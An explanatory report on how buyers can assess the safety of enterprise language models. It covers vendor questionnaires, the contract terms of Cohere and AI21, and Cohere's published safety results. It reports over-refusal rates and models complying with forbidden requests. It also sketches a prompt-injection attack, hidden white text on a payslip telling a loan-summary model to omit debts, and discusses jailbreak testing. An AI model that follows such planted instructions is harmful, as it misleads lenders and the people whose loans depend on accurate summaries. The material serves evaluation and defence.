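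Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, even though the form asks for them. Eighteen of these 21 mentioned a measure, such as the share of words a system gets wrong, but gave no figure. Other FactSheets gave figures that were of little use to a buyer. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another reported that its product cut the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90%, which doesn't measure how many mistakes the reports contain. None of the vendors that reported evaluations had used a public dataset, so a city could not repeat the tests or compare two products.

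The researchers scored vendors on how much they disclosed, not on whether it was true, so a vendor that invented a detailed test could score higher than an honest one that left the space blank.

Vendors gave several reasons for withholding information. One worried that competitors could use public records law to get whatever it told a city. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many build their products on another company's model and can't describe training data they have never seen. Cohere and AI21 trained their own models, so that reason would not apply to them, but a company that builds on Cohere's models can pass on only what Cohere has told it.

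The evidence on trust comes from interviews, which can't show how common a view is. Agency staff wanted solid information, particularly about training data, but acknowledged that they might lack the expertise to interpret it. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often fall back on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as signs of good practice. EDUCAUSE likewise tells vendors that most colleges will accept a recent SOC 2 Type II report as a thorough review. Buyers apparently trust auditors more than vendors' own answers, but those audits cover security and management.

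Some agencies found the FactSheet useful anyway, because a weak answer gave them something to follow up. One official recalled that a vendor answered as well as it could because it "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha.'" The researchers recommend using the form to start a conversation, then following up with audits, trials or tests. They also advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality based on a FactSheet alone.

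The study is limited as evidence about a company like Cohere. The vendor employees interviewed all worked for organisations of 200 people or fewer, and all the FactSheets were for products sold to American local governments. The researchers also took part in the coalition's meetings and shared their findings with members, which gave them good access but made them less independent. Three of the four researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University. The acknowledgements in the April 2026 version are blank, so it's unclear who funded the work.

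### A bank and its loan files

Suppose a bank wants to run one of Cohere's models on its own servers to summarise loan files for the staff who approve loans. It sends Cohere the AI-CAIQ and gets full answers.

The bank would learn how Cohere protects the model's files before delivery, whether it screens training data for tampering, and whether it tests the model against attacks. If Cohere added good evidence, the bank might also learn who ran those tests and how often. The bank would have to answer many of the questions about data centres and access rights itself, because the loan files would never leave its servers. The Cloud Security Alliance allows for this by publishing separate guidelines for model developers, cloud companies and customers. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, an auditor should check whether a customer has made its own assessment of the service's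 limitations and potential misuse.

The bank would not learn how often the model leaves a missed payment out of a summary. Cohere might have a general score for summarising, but a score on news articles is a poor guide to performance on an 80-page file of payslips, tax returns and letters, and only the bank has the documents to test that.

Its staff could take 300 closed files at random and list what each summary must contain, such as income, debts, guarantors and missed payments. They would then compare the lists with the model's summaries. Suppose they find no serious omission. The true rate could still be above zero, and a simple rule puts its upper limit, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of files checked:

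3 / 300 = 1%

If the bank handles 20,000 files a year, a rate of 1% would mean 200 seriously incomplete summaries. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, staff would have to check about 3,000 files and find no serious omissions. That would be expensive, so the bank might have its loan officers keep reading the original documents for large loans.

A second test would look for bias. Staff could copy a file, change only the applicant's name or address, and see whether the model describes the two applicants differently. One pair could differ by chance, so staff would need many pairs, and should also run some files twice unchanged to see how much the summaries vary when the input is the same.

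The bank should also test for prompt injection. An applicant could hide an instruction in tiny white letters on a payslip, telling the model to leave out any debts. Cohere may have tested the model against such tricks in general, but the bank's own software extracts the text from the documents and might not remove the hidden line.

Cohere may still know things that the bank can't easily find out by itself, such as what went wrong for other customers, what Cohere's expert attackers found, and how a new version differs from the last one. The bank could add a question such as "In your latest safety evaluation, how often did this version help with money laundering, and how did you test it?" Answering this requires a number and a method, unlike a question about whether the vendor filters outputs. The bank could also repeat the test before installing each new version.

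### Published answers

The GovAI Coalition keeps a registry of completed FactSheets, some of which are public. In an earlier form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the coalition warned vendors that their completed FactSheets could be made public. According to a coalition presentation, it also planned a section of the registry that only agencies could see, where they would share their experiences with vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues worked from both public and restricted FactSheets.

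Residents can learn useful things from these documents even when the test results are missing. One vendor trained its chatbot for residents on public government web pages. Another trained its building permit review tool on old project files from municipalities it didn't name. A third wrote that it deals with bias through "a mandatory human review process". A journalist could take that answer to the city and ask who reviews the tool's decisions and how often they overrule it.

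Confidential answers might be fuller, since an NDA would ease vendors' fears about competitors. But it would not help a vendor that doesn't know how another company trained the model it uses, or one that has never run a good test. Researchers would need public and private answers from the same vendors to measure the difference.

The Cloud Security Alliance also runs a public registry. It lists companies that submit an AI-CAIQ and publishes their documents, according to the alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The alliance announced that Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, was the first company to submit both an AI-CAIQ and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic has posted its certificate in the registry.

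A listing may cover a product's servers in more detail than its model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Infercom Inference-as-a-Service* (July 2026) is for a company that runs other developers' open models on its own hardware in Munich. Infercom can describe its encryption and how long it keeps data, but it depends on the developers for information about how they trained the models.

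Two web searches on 6 December 2026 found no registry listing for Cohere or AI21, but they did not cover the registry's own search page, so either company may be listed. The documents visible on Cohere's Trust Center on 26 October did not include a completed questionnaire, so a bank would probably have to ask for one or send its own.

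## What do the contracts promise, and what do they forbid?

A bank may lose the right to rely on a vendor's answers to its security questionnaire when it signs the vendor's standard contract. Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025), the contract for its hosted service, replaces all earlier "representations or other communications" between the two sides. Under AI21 Labs' *AI21 Models Terms of Service* (2024), customers agree that they are not relying on any statement outside the agreement.

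Suppose Cohere told the bank that its model helped with money laundering in 2% of test cases. The bank should have that figure written into the order form, which is part of the contract. Cohere reserves the right to amend the whole agreement unilaterally, so a careful bank would also rule out such changes to the clauses it has negotiated. With AI21, the order form would have to state that it overrides the standard terms, because the standard terms otherwise prevail when the two conflict.

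Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which usually stay private, but the standard terms are public. Cohere (2026) has separate terms, last updated in July, for customers who use its models through another company's cloud. A customer who installs Cohere's software on its own machines needs a different licence, possibly the client licence agreement on Cohere's website. AI21's terms cover hosted models and models that customers install themselves. AI21 probably won't issue new terms for its language models, since Calcalist reports that it is halting development of the Jamba family.

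Government contracts sometimes reveal clauses that are otherwise private, but a web search in December 2026 found no public-sector version of Cohere's terms. AI21 gives US agencies the same rights as other customers unless they negotiate a signed addendum.

For comparison, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms for businesses that use its models through Amazon's cloud.

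| | Cohere, hosted service | Cohere, other companies' clouds | AI21 models | Anthropic, through AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer content | Yes, unless the customer opts out | No | Only if the customer agrees in writing | No |
| Benchmarking | Banned | Banned | Competitive benchmarking banned | Not among the use restrictions |
| Changes to the terms | Take effect once Cohere posts notice | 30 days' notice | Both sides must sign | Usually 30 days' notice |
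| Usual limit on the vendor's liability | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees or US$500, whichever is greater | 6 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

### Customer data

Cohere's hosted-service contract gives it an "irrevocable" right to use customers' data to improve its products. Cohere may also share prompts and training files with other companies, which can use them for their own purposes if their own terms allow it. But under Cohere's Enterprise Data Commitments, a web page dated December 2025, paying customers can opt out of training on their prompts and the model's answers. The opt-out applies only to data created afterwards, and the contract doesn't mention it, so the bank should opt out on the first day and have the opt-out added to its order form.

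AI21's promise not to train on customers' content without written agreement fits Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, in which the company listed data from its own products, used "with user permission", among its training sources. The equivalent clause in AI21 Labs' *AI21 Studio Terms of Service* (2023) contained no such promise, so the later version of the terms protects customers better.

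Cohere deletes logged prompts and answers from its hosted service after 30 days, unless a law or contract requires it to keep them longer or it suspects misuse. Some customers can arrange for Cohere to log nothing. AI21 offered a similar option for individual requests, keeping only what it needed for billing.

Under the hosted-service contract, customers also may not submit personal information, apart from their own users' business contact details, unless they have a separate agreement with Cohere. An employee who included a client's name in a question could therefore put the bank in breach.

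Neither Cohere's hosted-service contract nor AI21's terms require the vendor to tell customers about a security breach, although customers must report unauthorised use of their accounts. The vendor's duty is probably in the data processing addendum, because EU privacy law requires a company that handles personal data for a client to report breaches to that client. Customers can request either company's addendum by email. A breach clause would cover stolen data but not dangerous advice from a model.

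### Who pays for a wrong answer

Cohere refuses to promise that any output is accurate or "can or should be relied upon by customer for any purpose whatsoever". AI21 also supplies outputs "as is", but guarantees that the service will work largely as documented. A customer who finds that it doesn't has ten days to report the problem, and AI21 must then correct it.

That guarantee might help if the documentation described a safety feature that didn't work. But AI21 defines documentation as operational guides and manuals, and explicitly excludes marketing material. A claim about "high ethical and security standards" in a blog post would not count, and it is unclear whether a model card would.

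Both companies also promise to cover a customer's losses from legal claims that the company's products infringe intellectual property, including claims that an output copies somebody's work. This promise, called an indemnity, doesn't cover claims that an answer hurt someone. If the bank's assistant left a payment out of a loan summary and the applicant sued, the bank would have to defend itself.

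A customer might also have to defend the vendor. AI21's customers must cover its losses from claims that arise "directly or indirectly" from their use of the service. Cohere's hosted-service customers must cover losses connected with using the service alongside other companies' software, as most business applications do.

A bank that paid Cohere $20,000 a month for the hosted service could usually recover at most $240,000 in total. Cohere also excludes lost profits and losses from "inaccurate information", so the bank might recover nothing for a bad summary. The equivalent limit with AI21 would be $120,000.

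These clauses determine who bears a loss, but they contain no information about how likely one is. The customer has a strong reason to find out, because it would bear most of the loss.

### Changes and audits

A customer's own tests can go out of date without warning. Cohere may change its programming interface and documentation "at any time and without notice", and may modify the hosted service as it likes, but it promises seven days' notice of a price change. If the bank tested the assistant in June, it would have no contractual right to be told that Cohere changed the model in October.

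AI21 may also change features without notice, but it may not remove important functions that the customer ordered unless it is improving them. This restriction wouldn't necessarily prevent a change that made harmful answers more common, since the function would still be there. For models on other companies' clouds, Cohere doesn't have to support any version older than the two most recent updates. Customers who want support therefore have to keep upgrading, and they should test each new version.

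The audit rights in these contracts belong to the vendors. AI21 may audit how a customer uses its service, and the customer has to provide the access AI21 reasonably needs. Cohere can ask hosted-service customers for free access to their applications to check that they follow the rules. A customer gets no matching right to inspect the vendor, though banks may negotiate one because their supervisors expect it.

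Neither company's standard terms give customers a right to see safety evaluation results or to hear about safety problems the vendor discovers later. A customer who wants either right has to negotiate for it.

### May a customer test the model and publish the results?

Cohere forbids customers to use its services "for the purpose of benchmarking or conducting competitive analysis". The hosted-service contract also bans accessing the service to monitor its "availability, performance or functionality". Read literally, that ban could stop a customer from measuring how often the model makes mistakes.

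Yet both vendors expect customers to check the model's outputs. When customers use Cohere's models on other companies' clouds, Cohere makes them solely responsible for "evaluating Customer Outputs for accuracy and appropriateness". AI21 recommends that customers "carefully test, review, and vet" outputs before using them. A bank that checked 300 loan summaries against the original files would be doing roughly what the vendors ask. If it also ran the files through a competitor's model and ranked the two models, it would come much closer to benchmarking. Neither company defines the boundary between evaluation and benchmarking, so the bank should describe its planned tests in the order form.

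Adversarial tests, in which someone deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, are more clearly restricted. In its Usage Policy, Cohere bans attempts to bypass its restrictions through prompt injection or jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The policy applies to all of Cohere's products, including those a customer runs privately. A bank that hid an instruction on a payslip to see whether the model obeyed it could argue that it was testing its own software, but it would be wise to get Cohere's permission first. AI21 bans stress tests, penetration tests and vulnerability scans of its technology, with no exception for research.

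AI21 is also stricter about publication. Customers need its written approval to publish test results or any "other performance data". Cohere has no separate clause about publishing results, but its confidentiality clauses are broad. In the hosted-service contract, they cover "any and all information" of Cohere's that a customer obtains through the agreement, with exceptions such as information that is already public. Cohere and a customer could disagree about whether this covers an error rate the customer measured.

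AI21 limits its own liability but not the customer's. A customer who breaks the usage restrictions can also be liable for indirect losses, which are usually excluded. A university that published an unapproved test could in principle owe AI21 more than it had ever paid for the service. These documents contain no evidence that either company has sued a customer over a test, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against publication.

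A vendor can sell models to businesses without banning benchmarking. The use restrictions in Anthropic's AWS terms cover competing products, resale and reverse engineering, but not benchmarking or publishing results. Customers must also follow a separate usage policy, which limits which attacks they can run.

### Secrecy and protected testing

Cohere does not explain its benchmarking ban in the contract, but it puts benchmarking next to "competitive" purposes, which suggests it wants to stop rivals from studying its products. AI21 is more explicit about confidentiality in general, and has customers acknowledge that disclosure would cause "substantial harm for which damages alone would not be a sufficient remedy".

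Security is also a good reason to delay some publications, because a working jailbreak can help attackers as soon as it appears online. Cohere could respond quickly on its hosted service, but customers with private deployments might each have to install an update, and some would take weeks. Vendors can also reasonably worry about careless tests, such as one that presents results from an old version of a model as current.

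Researchers reply that they have to try to defeat a safeguard to find out whether it works. If they need the vendor's permission, the vendor can refuse the people most likely to embarrass it. Even without a refusal, researchers may avoid a test that could get them banned or sued. Many have therefore asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find.

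Cohere offers rewards for reports of computer security vulnerabilities and publishes rules for the people who look for them. For model safety, it says it "encourages responsible security and safety research", but researchers whose work falls outside the security rules have to write to its safety team for authorisation. The policy sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't list grounds for refusal.

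The security argument justifies delaying disclosure of a dangerous weakness while the vendor fixes it, but it is a much weaker reason to stop customers from publishing error rates. A report that a model missed 3 payments in 300 loan files would help other banks and be of almost no use to an attacker. Vendors could let customers publish such figures if they name the model version and describe the test, and still ask them to wait before releasing a working attack.

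If a vendor also releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can test it without an account. They must follow the model's licence instead of the service contract, and their results may not apply to the version that customers buy.

### Who watches a private deployment?

Cohere logs and monitors use of its hosted service. If it detects possible misuse, its safety and security teams may read the prompts and answers. They may also use flagged examples, with customers' names removed, to test how well its models detect safety problems. Cohere can't monitor in the same way when it logs nothing, so it allows that arrangement only for enterprise customers who make extra commitments about their use.

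In a private deployment, Cohere receives no prompts, answers or logs. It may receive usage data, such as how often people use the product and how much text they submit. From this it could detect a sudden rise in activity, but not what anyone asked. The same is true when a customer uses a Cohere model through another company's cloud. In a privacy notice about model training, Cohere (2026) stated that "in most cases" customers use its products in their own or third-party environments, which is consistent with Sacra's revenue estimate.

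Cohere divides the job of monitoring between itself and its customers in its frontier safety framework, its published policy for managing risks from its models. Where Cohere has "direct visibility", it watches for malicious prompts and cuts off accounts that abuse its systems. When customers deploy privately or through another company's platform, Cohere works with them so that they "understand and recognize their responsibility" for monitoring. In the same framework, Cohere rates the likelihood that someone in a business will use its models to write malware as low, because businesses typically control what their staff do. That may well be true of a large bank, but a small company might install the model and never check the logs.

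AI21's terms give it somewhat more oversight on paper, since its right to audit also covers installed models. But the terms mention audits mainly in connection with fees, and an occasional audit would be a poor substitute for monitoring. AI21's usage guidelines also required customers to have a person check any generated text before it went to a public audience of more than 100 people.

### Where a report of a harmful answer goes

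Suppose an employee of the bank asks a privately deployed Cohere model how to split a payment to avoid money-laundering checks, and the model gives a workable answer. At first only the employee knows. The bank finds out if it keeps logs and somebody reads them, or if a colleague reports it.

Three weeks later a compliance officer finds the exchange. Cohere's Usage Policy forbids illegal activities and asks anyone who learns of a violation to notify Cohere "immediately". Both of Cohere's standard contracts also require customers to report users who break the rules. A private licence may well contain the same requirement, but the bank would need to check its own copy.

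The duty to report is less clear if the employee did nothing wrong. A trainer preparing a course might ask the model how criminals split payments and get far more detail than the course needs. No user has broken the contract, but the policy's request to report violations also covers outputs. If the model leaves a debt out of a loan summary, the bank probably doesn't have to tell Cohere.

Once Cohere has the report, the standard terms don't require it to investigate, reply or warn other customers who run the same version. A second bank with the same model would hear about the problem only if Cohere decided to tell it, which Cohere would often be free to do. In the hosted-service contract, for example, documents that customers send about the service count as feedback, which Cohere may disclose to anyone. Cohere also has a commercial interest in fixing a serious fault, and its framework describes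 working with customers to supply updated software when they find vulnerabilities.

The bank could not freely pass on Cohere's explanation of what went wrong, because the explanation would normally be confidential. AI21's customers own their outputs, and so do Cohere's customers who use its models through another company's cloud, so both groups could probably show a journalist one bad answer. AI21's customers would still need approval to publish how often such answers occur.

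A regulator could obtain more information. Cohere lets customers disclose confidential information when the law or an order from an administrative body requires it, as long as they notify Cohere where they legally can. The exception doesn't clearly cover a bank that volunteers the information. If the employee had moved money, the bank might have to report the suspicious payment to the authorities, but it could do so without mentioning the model.

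In its Usage Policy, Cohere firmly commits to reporting child sexual abuse material it becomes aware of to the authorities, but makes no such commitment for other kinds of misuse. In a private deployment, it would usually learn of such material only if the customer told it.

The bank could improve on the standard terms by asking Cohere to report, within ten days, any serious safety failure that another customer finds in the same version. Cohere could describe the failure without naming the other customer. The promise would be most useful if every customer also agreed to report such failures to Cohere, since Cohere can't pass on a problem it never hears about.

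## What do Cohere and AI21 publish about the safety of their models?

A bank that hasn't negotiated access to safety evaluation results has to rely on what the vendor has published. Cohere published detailed results for its Command A model in 2025, but searches in December 2026 found none for Command A+, its more capable successor. AI21's most detailed figures are for a model it retired within weeks of publishing them.

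### Command R and Command R+

Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, last updated on 31 October 2024, covers two earlier models that write text and answer questions from a customer's documents. Its safety tests are about bias and use BOLD, a public set of nearly 24,000 prompts on professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. The model continues each prompt, and software scores the text on measures such as how positive it sounds about the people it describes. Cohere concluded that both models "show a lack of bias" and very rarely produce toxic text.

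The card's advice on use may be more useful to a bank than the bias results. Cohere recommends against using the models on their own to decide who gets financial services, jobs or housing, so a loan officer should still decide each loan. Cohere also warns that the models can still produce toxic text, especially in long conversations, and that it evaluated 13 of the 23 supported languages less rigorously than the other ten.

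BOLD's prompts don't ask for harmful material, so its results are a poor guide to how a model responds when someone does. In 2025, Cohere published results for Command R+ Refresh, an updated version of Command R+ that it used as a baseline for Command A. The model answered safely only 30.2% of the time when given prompts meant to draw out harmful content. A customer who had read the card in 2024 would probably have expected a much higher figure.

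### Command A

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) is a technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model. For its main safety test, Cohere chose five kinds of content that its models should not produce: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sexual content. It gave each model prompts likely to elicit such content, and another language model judged whether the answers were safe. Specialist staff also labelled some answers so that Cohere could check the automated judgments.

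The table gives the percentage of safe answers for five of the models. Cohere ran this test without any safety instructions, as someone might use a downloaded model.

| Model | Overall | Misinformation | Self-harm | Child exploitation | Sexual content | Violence and hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 70.4 | 67.9 | 61.2 | 87.5 | 63.1 | 89.7 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 30.2 | 42.3 | 21.9 | 45.9 | 5.1 | 47.3 |
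| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 76.9 | 90.4 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 76.9 | 69.9 | 33.7 | 95.5 | 84.4 |

Cohere defines the overall score as the plain average of the five category scores, but Command A's category scores average 73.9, not the published 70.4, and Claude's average 90.7, not 80.0. The published scores for smaller models do match their averages. Cohere may have made a mistake with the large models, or it may have counted something that the table leaves out. Command A ranks third among the large models either way, but using the averages widens its gap behind Claude from about 10 points to about 17, which makes Cohere's claim that Command A was "closely following" Claude harder to accept. Outsiders can spot the discrepancy because Cohere published the score for each category.

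Cohere also had a panel of language models compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The panel picked the safer answer, or the better-written and more useful one if both were equally safe. Claude won only 26.4% of its comparisons with Command A, even though it gave safe answers more often. Cohere says this is because Command A engages with sensitive questions where Claude often gives a vague refusal. That may be a good reason to prefer Command A, but the percentages of safe answers are more useful to a buyer who wants to know how often a model produces harmful content. The panel also disagreed with human judges on more than one pair in five.

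Business customers can choose between two safety modes. Strict mode rules out profanity and any discussion of the five topics, while contextual mode allows sexual content and factual discussion of the five topics. Cohere tested each mode with one set of prompts that the model should always answer and another that it should always refuse, then averaged the model's success rates on the two sets. Command A scored 87.5% in strict mode, where it wrongly refused 10.2% of the acceptable prompts, and 75.4% in contextual mode, where it wrongly refused 8.3%.

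Cohere doesn't state how often the model refused the prompts it should have refused, but the other figures imply it:

Strict mode: 2 × 87.5 − (100 − 10.2) = 85.2%

Contextual mode: 2 × 75.4 − (100 − 8.3) = 59.1%

If Cohere calculated the averages as it describes, Command A complied with about 15% of forbidden requests in strict mode and 41% in contextual mode. A bank choosing contextual mode would want to see which requests those were. Claude and GPT-4o scored higher overall than Command A in contextual mode, at 82.5% and 77.8%, but Cohere left them out of its main comparison because it considers them competitors only in strict mode.

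A model can also be too cautious and refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. On XSTest, a public set of such questions, Command A refused 1.1%, compared with 3.6% for Claude and 5.6% for GPT-4o. On Cohere's own harder set, Command A refused 7.1%.

For the fairness test, Cohere had models summarise how well a résumé suited a job, then changed the candidate's apparent race or gender and repeated the task. It ran every case five times and compared the summaries on measures such as reading ease and how favourably they described the candidate. Changing the gender made no statistically significant difference to Command A's summaries, but changing the race made a significant difference in about 1% of tests. The figure for race was 0% for Claude and about 4% for Command R7B, Cohere's small model.

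A bank running this kind of test on its loan files would also need to check the summaries' content, because two summaries can sound equally favourable even if one omits a qualification or a debt. Cohere points out that most unfairness in a hiring system arises earlier, when software selects which résumés to consider. Cohere tested Command A with a method from a 2025 paper by Preethi Seshadri and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, who are both on the model's author list.

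Cohere also tested Command A's safety in nine priority languages, with translated prompts about misinformation and about violence and hate. In five of these languages, including Arabic and German, no competing model was both safer and less prone to needless refusals. Command A supports 23 languages, so more than half have no published safety result.

The five categories in the published safety tests also leave out weapons, cyberattacks and financial crime, which would matter to outsiders or to a bank. A bank can't learn from the evaluation whether Command A would explain how to avoid money-laundering checks, or how often it obeys an instruction hidden in a document.

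### Command A+

Cohere released Command A+ on 20 May 2026 as an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The model has 218 billion parameters, of which it uses 25 billion at a time.

Cohere's model card for Command A+ on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, covers the model's design, languages and hardware requirements. It contains no safety results and refers readers to Cohere's launch post, *Introducing Command A+* (2026), for more detail. The post has many results on capability and speed but none on safety. Cohere's documentation page lists safety modes among the model's features and mentions filtering the training data for "toxic or harmful content", but gives no safety results. It also links to Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026), which EU law requires Cohere to publish.

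Searches of the preprint server arXiv and the general web on 6 December 2026 found no technical report for Command A+. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), an outside study of the model's internal workings, cites the launch post as its source on the model, which suggests that no fuller report was available in June either. Cohere nevertheless called Command A+ "transparent" in a press release and directed readers to its blog for technical information.

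Cohere probably did run some of these tests, since its policy is to evaluate every model before launch, and it may share the results with customers who ask. The documents visible in its trust portal on 26 October did not include any results.

Cohere published comparisons of Command A+ with earlier models on capability. On a test of customer-service tasks for a telephone company, Command A+ scored 85%, up from 37% for the earlier Command A Reasoning. On a set of hard programming tasks, the score rose from 3% to 25%. Readers have no equivalent figures for how often the model produces harmful content.

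The safety results for Command A can't fill this gap, because Command A+ is better at using software tools, supports 48 languages instead of 23, and accepts images. An instruction that an applicant hid on a payslip might previously have reached the model only if the bank's software extracted the words, but Command A+ can read a picture of the payslip directly.

The missing results also affect people who never deal with Cohere's sales staff. Hugging Face counted 86,408 downloads of one compressed version of the model in one month. Someone who downloads it for free has no contract to negotiate and no obvious way to get a confidential test report, so the public documents may be the only safety information they see.

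### Cohere's rule for launching a model

Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025. Researchers from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, commented on it before publication.

In the framework, Cohere judges each harm by how likely and how severe it would be in a business. It rates discrimination by a résumé-summarising tool as high on both counts, and insecure code as medium to high on both. It considers child sexual abuse material extremely severe but, like malware, unlikely under a company's usual controls. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would present different risks in a consumer chatbot.

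That reasoning fits the bank's assistant much better than Command A+. Anyone can build a consumer chatbot on an open-weight model, and a person running it at home has no employer checking the logs. Cohere recognised this difference in the Command A report, where it separately tested the model for use outside Cohere's control. An assessment of Command A+ would also need to test for that use separately.

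Cohere does not set capability thresholds, as many other developers do in their frameworks. A threshold might be the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a developer whose model reached it would have to add safeguards or stop. Cohere argues that research on these dangers is immature, and that studies of biological risk often look only at access to information, without considering the other steps an attacker needs or comparing the model with an ordinary internet search. It prefers to concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

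Cohere had a point that some early studies were weak, but researchers can do better ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, mentions trials in which Anthropic measured how much novices benefited from access to a model. OpenAI also reported that some of its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Cohere's models are less capable than the leading ones, so they may well give less help. Cohere could make that argument more convincingly by publishing a test of Command A+ than by pointing to gaps in other people's research.

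Cohere's chief executive delegates to the Chief Scientist the final decision on whether a model is ready, which is based on a last round of performance and safety tests. A model is acceptable if it shows "no significant regressions", meaning that it is not noticeably worse than earlier versions. Cohere calls this its "bright line". Before major releases, Cohere also has an outside firm test the security of the software package that contains the model.

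Cohere's Command A report includes scores for earlier models, so readers can partly check how this rule would work. All figures below are percentages.

| Test | Command R+ Refresh | Command A | Command R Refresh | Command R7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, overall | 30.2 | 70.4 | 31.3 | 58.2 |
| Strict mode score | 70.0 | 87.5 | 68.0 | 62.3 |
| Contextual mode score | 61.8 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
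| Wrong refusals, XSTest | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Wrong refusals, Cohere's own set | 5.3 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 11.8 |

Command A improved on Command R+ Refresh in every row except the last. The percentages in that row are consistent with a set of 170 prompts. If that was the size, wrong refusals rose from nine to twelve, which could easily be chance. Command A would pass under any reasonable reading of the rule.

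Command R7B is harder to judge. It gave far more safe answers than Command R Refresh, but it followed both safety modes less well, and its wrong refusals on Cohere's own set would have risen from 4 to 20 out of 170. Cohere released Command R7B before it published the framework, so it did not break its own rule. Cohere could also argue that a very small model needs a different comparison. The framework leaves Cohere to decide which earlier model to compare against, whether a gain on one test makes up for a loss on another, and how large a loss is "significant".

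To check whether a launch followed the rule, an outsider would need the old scores, the new scores and those decisions. For Command A+, the public has some old scores and no new ones. Researchers could download the model and run XSTest themselves, but much of Cohere's safety testing uses the company's own prompts, so they couldn't repeat the tests that the Chief Scientist relied on.

A company could follow the rule and still release an unsafe model, because the rule compares a model only with its predecessors. A successor to Command R+ Refresh that answered safely 30% of the time would have passed on that measure. The rule also allows small losses to add up. If Cohere treated a two-point fall as insignificant, five in a row would take its models from 90% safe answers to 80%. And a more capable model can do more damage at the same failure rate, because the malware it writes is more likely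 to work.

Cohere also writes in the framework that it evaluates new versions with standard benchmarks "like BOLD" and publishes the results. It did so for Command R and Command R+. For Command A, it listed XSTest and internal tests instead of BOLD, but it published so much else that it arguably kept to the spirit of the statement. No published safety results could be found for Command A+, so Cohere seems to have stopped this practice.

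### How outside raters scored the framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%, against a median of 18% and a top score of 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

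Cohere's score partly reflects a disagreement about which risks matter. The criteria are about catastrophic risks, and Cohere deliberately wrote its framework about more ordinary ones, so it was bound to score badly on many of the criteria. It would have had less reason to object to the governance criteria, such as who can challenge a decision to launch. Cohere did get 25% for mentioning a role similar to a chief risk officer, while the median company got 0%.

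Other companies share some of Cohere's weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable meaning. Cohere uses "significant" in the same way. The scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company could do more or less in practice than its framework requires.

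METR compared the frameworks but did not score them. It found four of its nine common elements in Cohere's framework: protection of the model's parameters from theft, safeguards on use, accountability, and a plan for updates. It did not find capability thresholds, conditions for halting development or deployment, a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, or a schedule for evaluations.

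Cohere could dispute parts of that list, since it commits to testing throughout development and before launch, and its rule on regressions would hold back a model that got worse. But METR was looking for a commitment to stop when a dangerous capability appears. Under Cohere's rule, a model that became good at helping with weapons could still launch if its scores on the existing tests did not fall.

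### AI21's documentation, code of conduct and OECD report

AI21 Labs describes the limitations of its Jamba models in general terms on their documentation page. For example, AI21 says that answers can be inconsistent or include "seemingly random sentences", and that the models work best in English. The page covers one model from July 2025 and two from January 2026, and gives no safety test results for any of them. It also gives conflicting knowledge cutoff dates, 22 August 2024 and March 2024, which suggests that AI21 copied some of the text from the page for an older model.

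AI21 published much more about the previous generation, Jamba 1.5. AI21's *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI* sets out 60 rules for how a model should behave when businesses use it. Some cover obvious harms, such as requests for unlawful content. Others are narrower, such as one that prohibits the model from presenting its answers as coming from a human financial advisor.

AI21 wrote 1,000 "attack prompts" for each rule, 60,000 in all, designed to make the models break it. A language model then scored every answer from 1 (full compliance) to 10 (extreme violation). AI21 wanted an average of no more than 6 from the models alone, and no more than 5 when it added a standing instruction to follow the code. Both models met the first target, with averages of 5.906 for Jamba 1.5 Large and 5.449 for Jamba 1.5 Mini, but narrowly missed the second, with 5.062 and 5.070.

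An average of 5 is hard to interpret because it could come from a model that always gave mildly unsuitable answers, or from one that behaved perfectly half the time, scoring 1, and broke the rules badly the other half, scoring 9. A bank would care a great deal about the difference. The averages for individual rules also vary widely. On one rule, Jamba 1.5 Large scored 8.0 without the instruction and 7.5 with it.

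AI21 was more open than Cohere about its methods, though. It published all 60 rules, a sample of the instructions to the judging model, and the full standing instruction for customers to copy. It said that anyone could inspect the attack prompts. A customer who disagreed with the scoring could in principle repeat the test with a different judging model, which isn't possible with Cohere's internal prompts.

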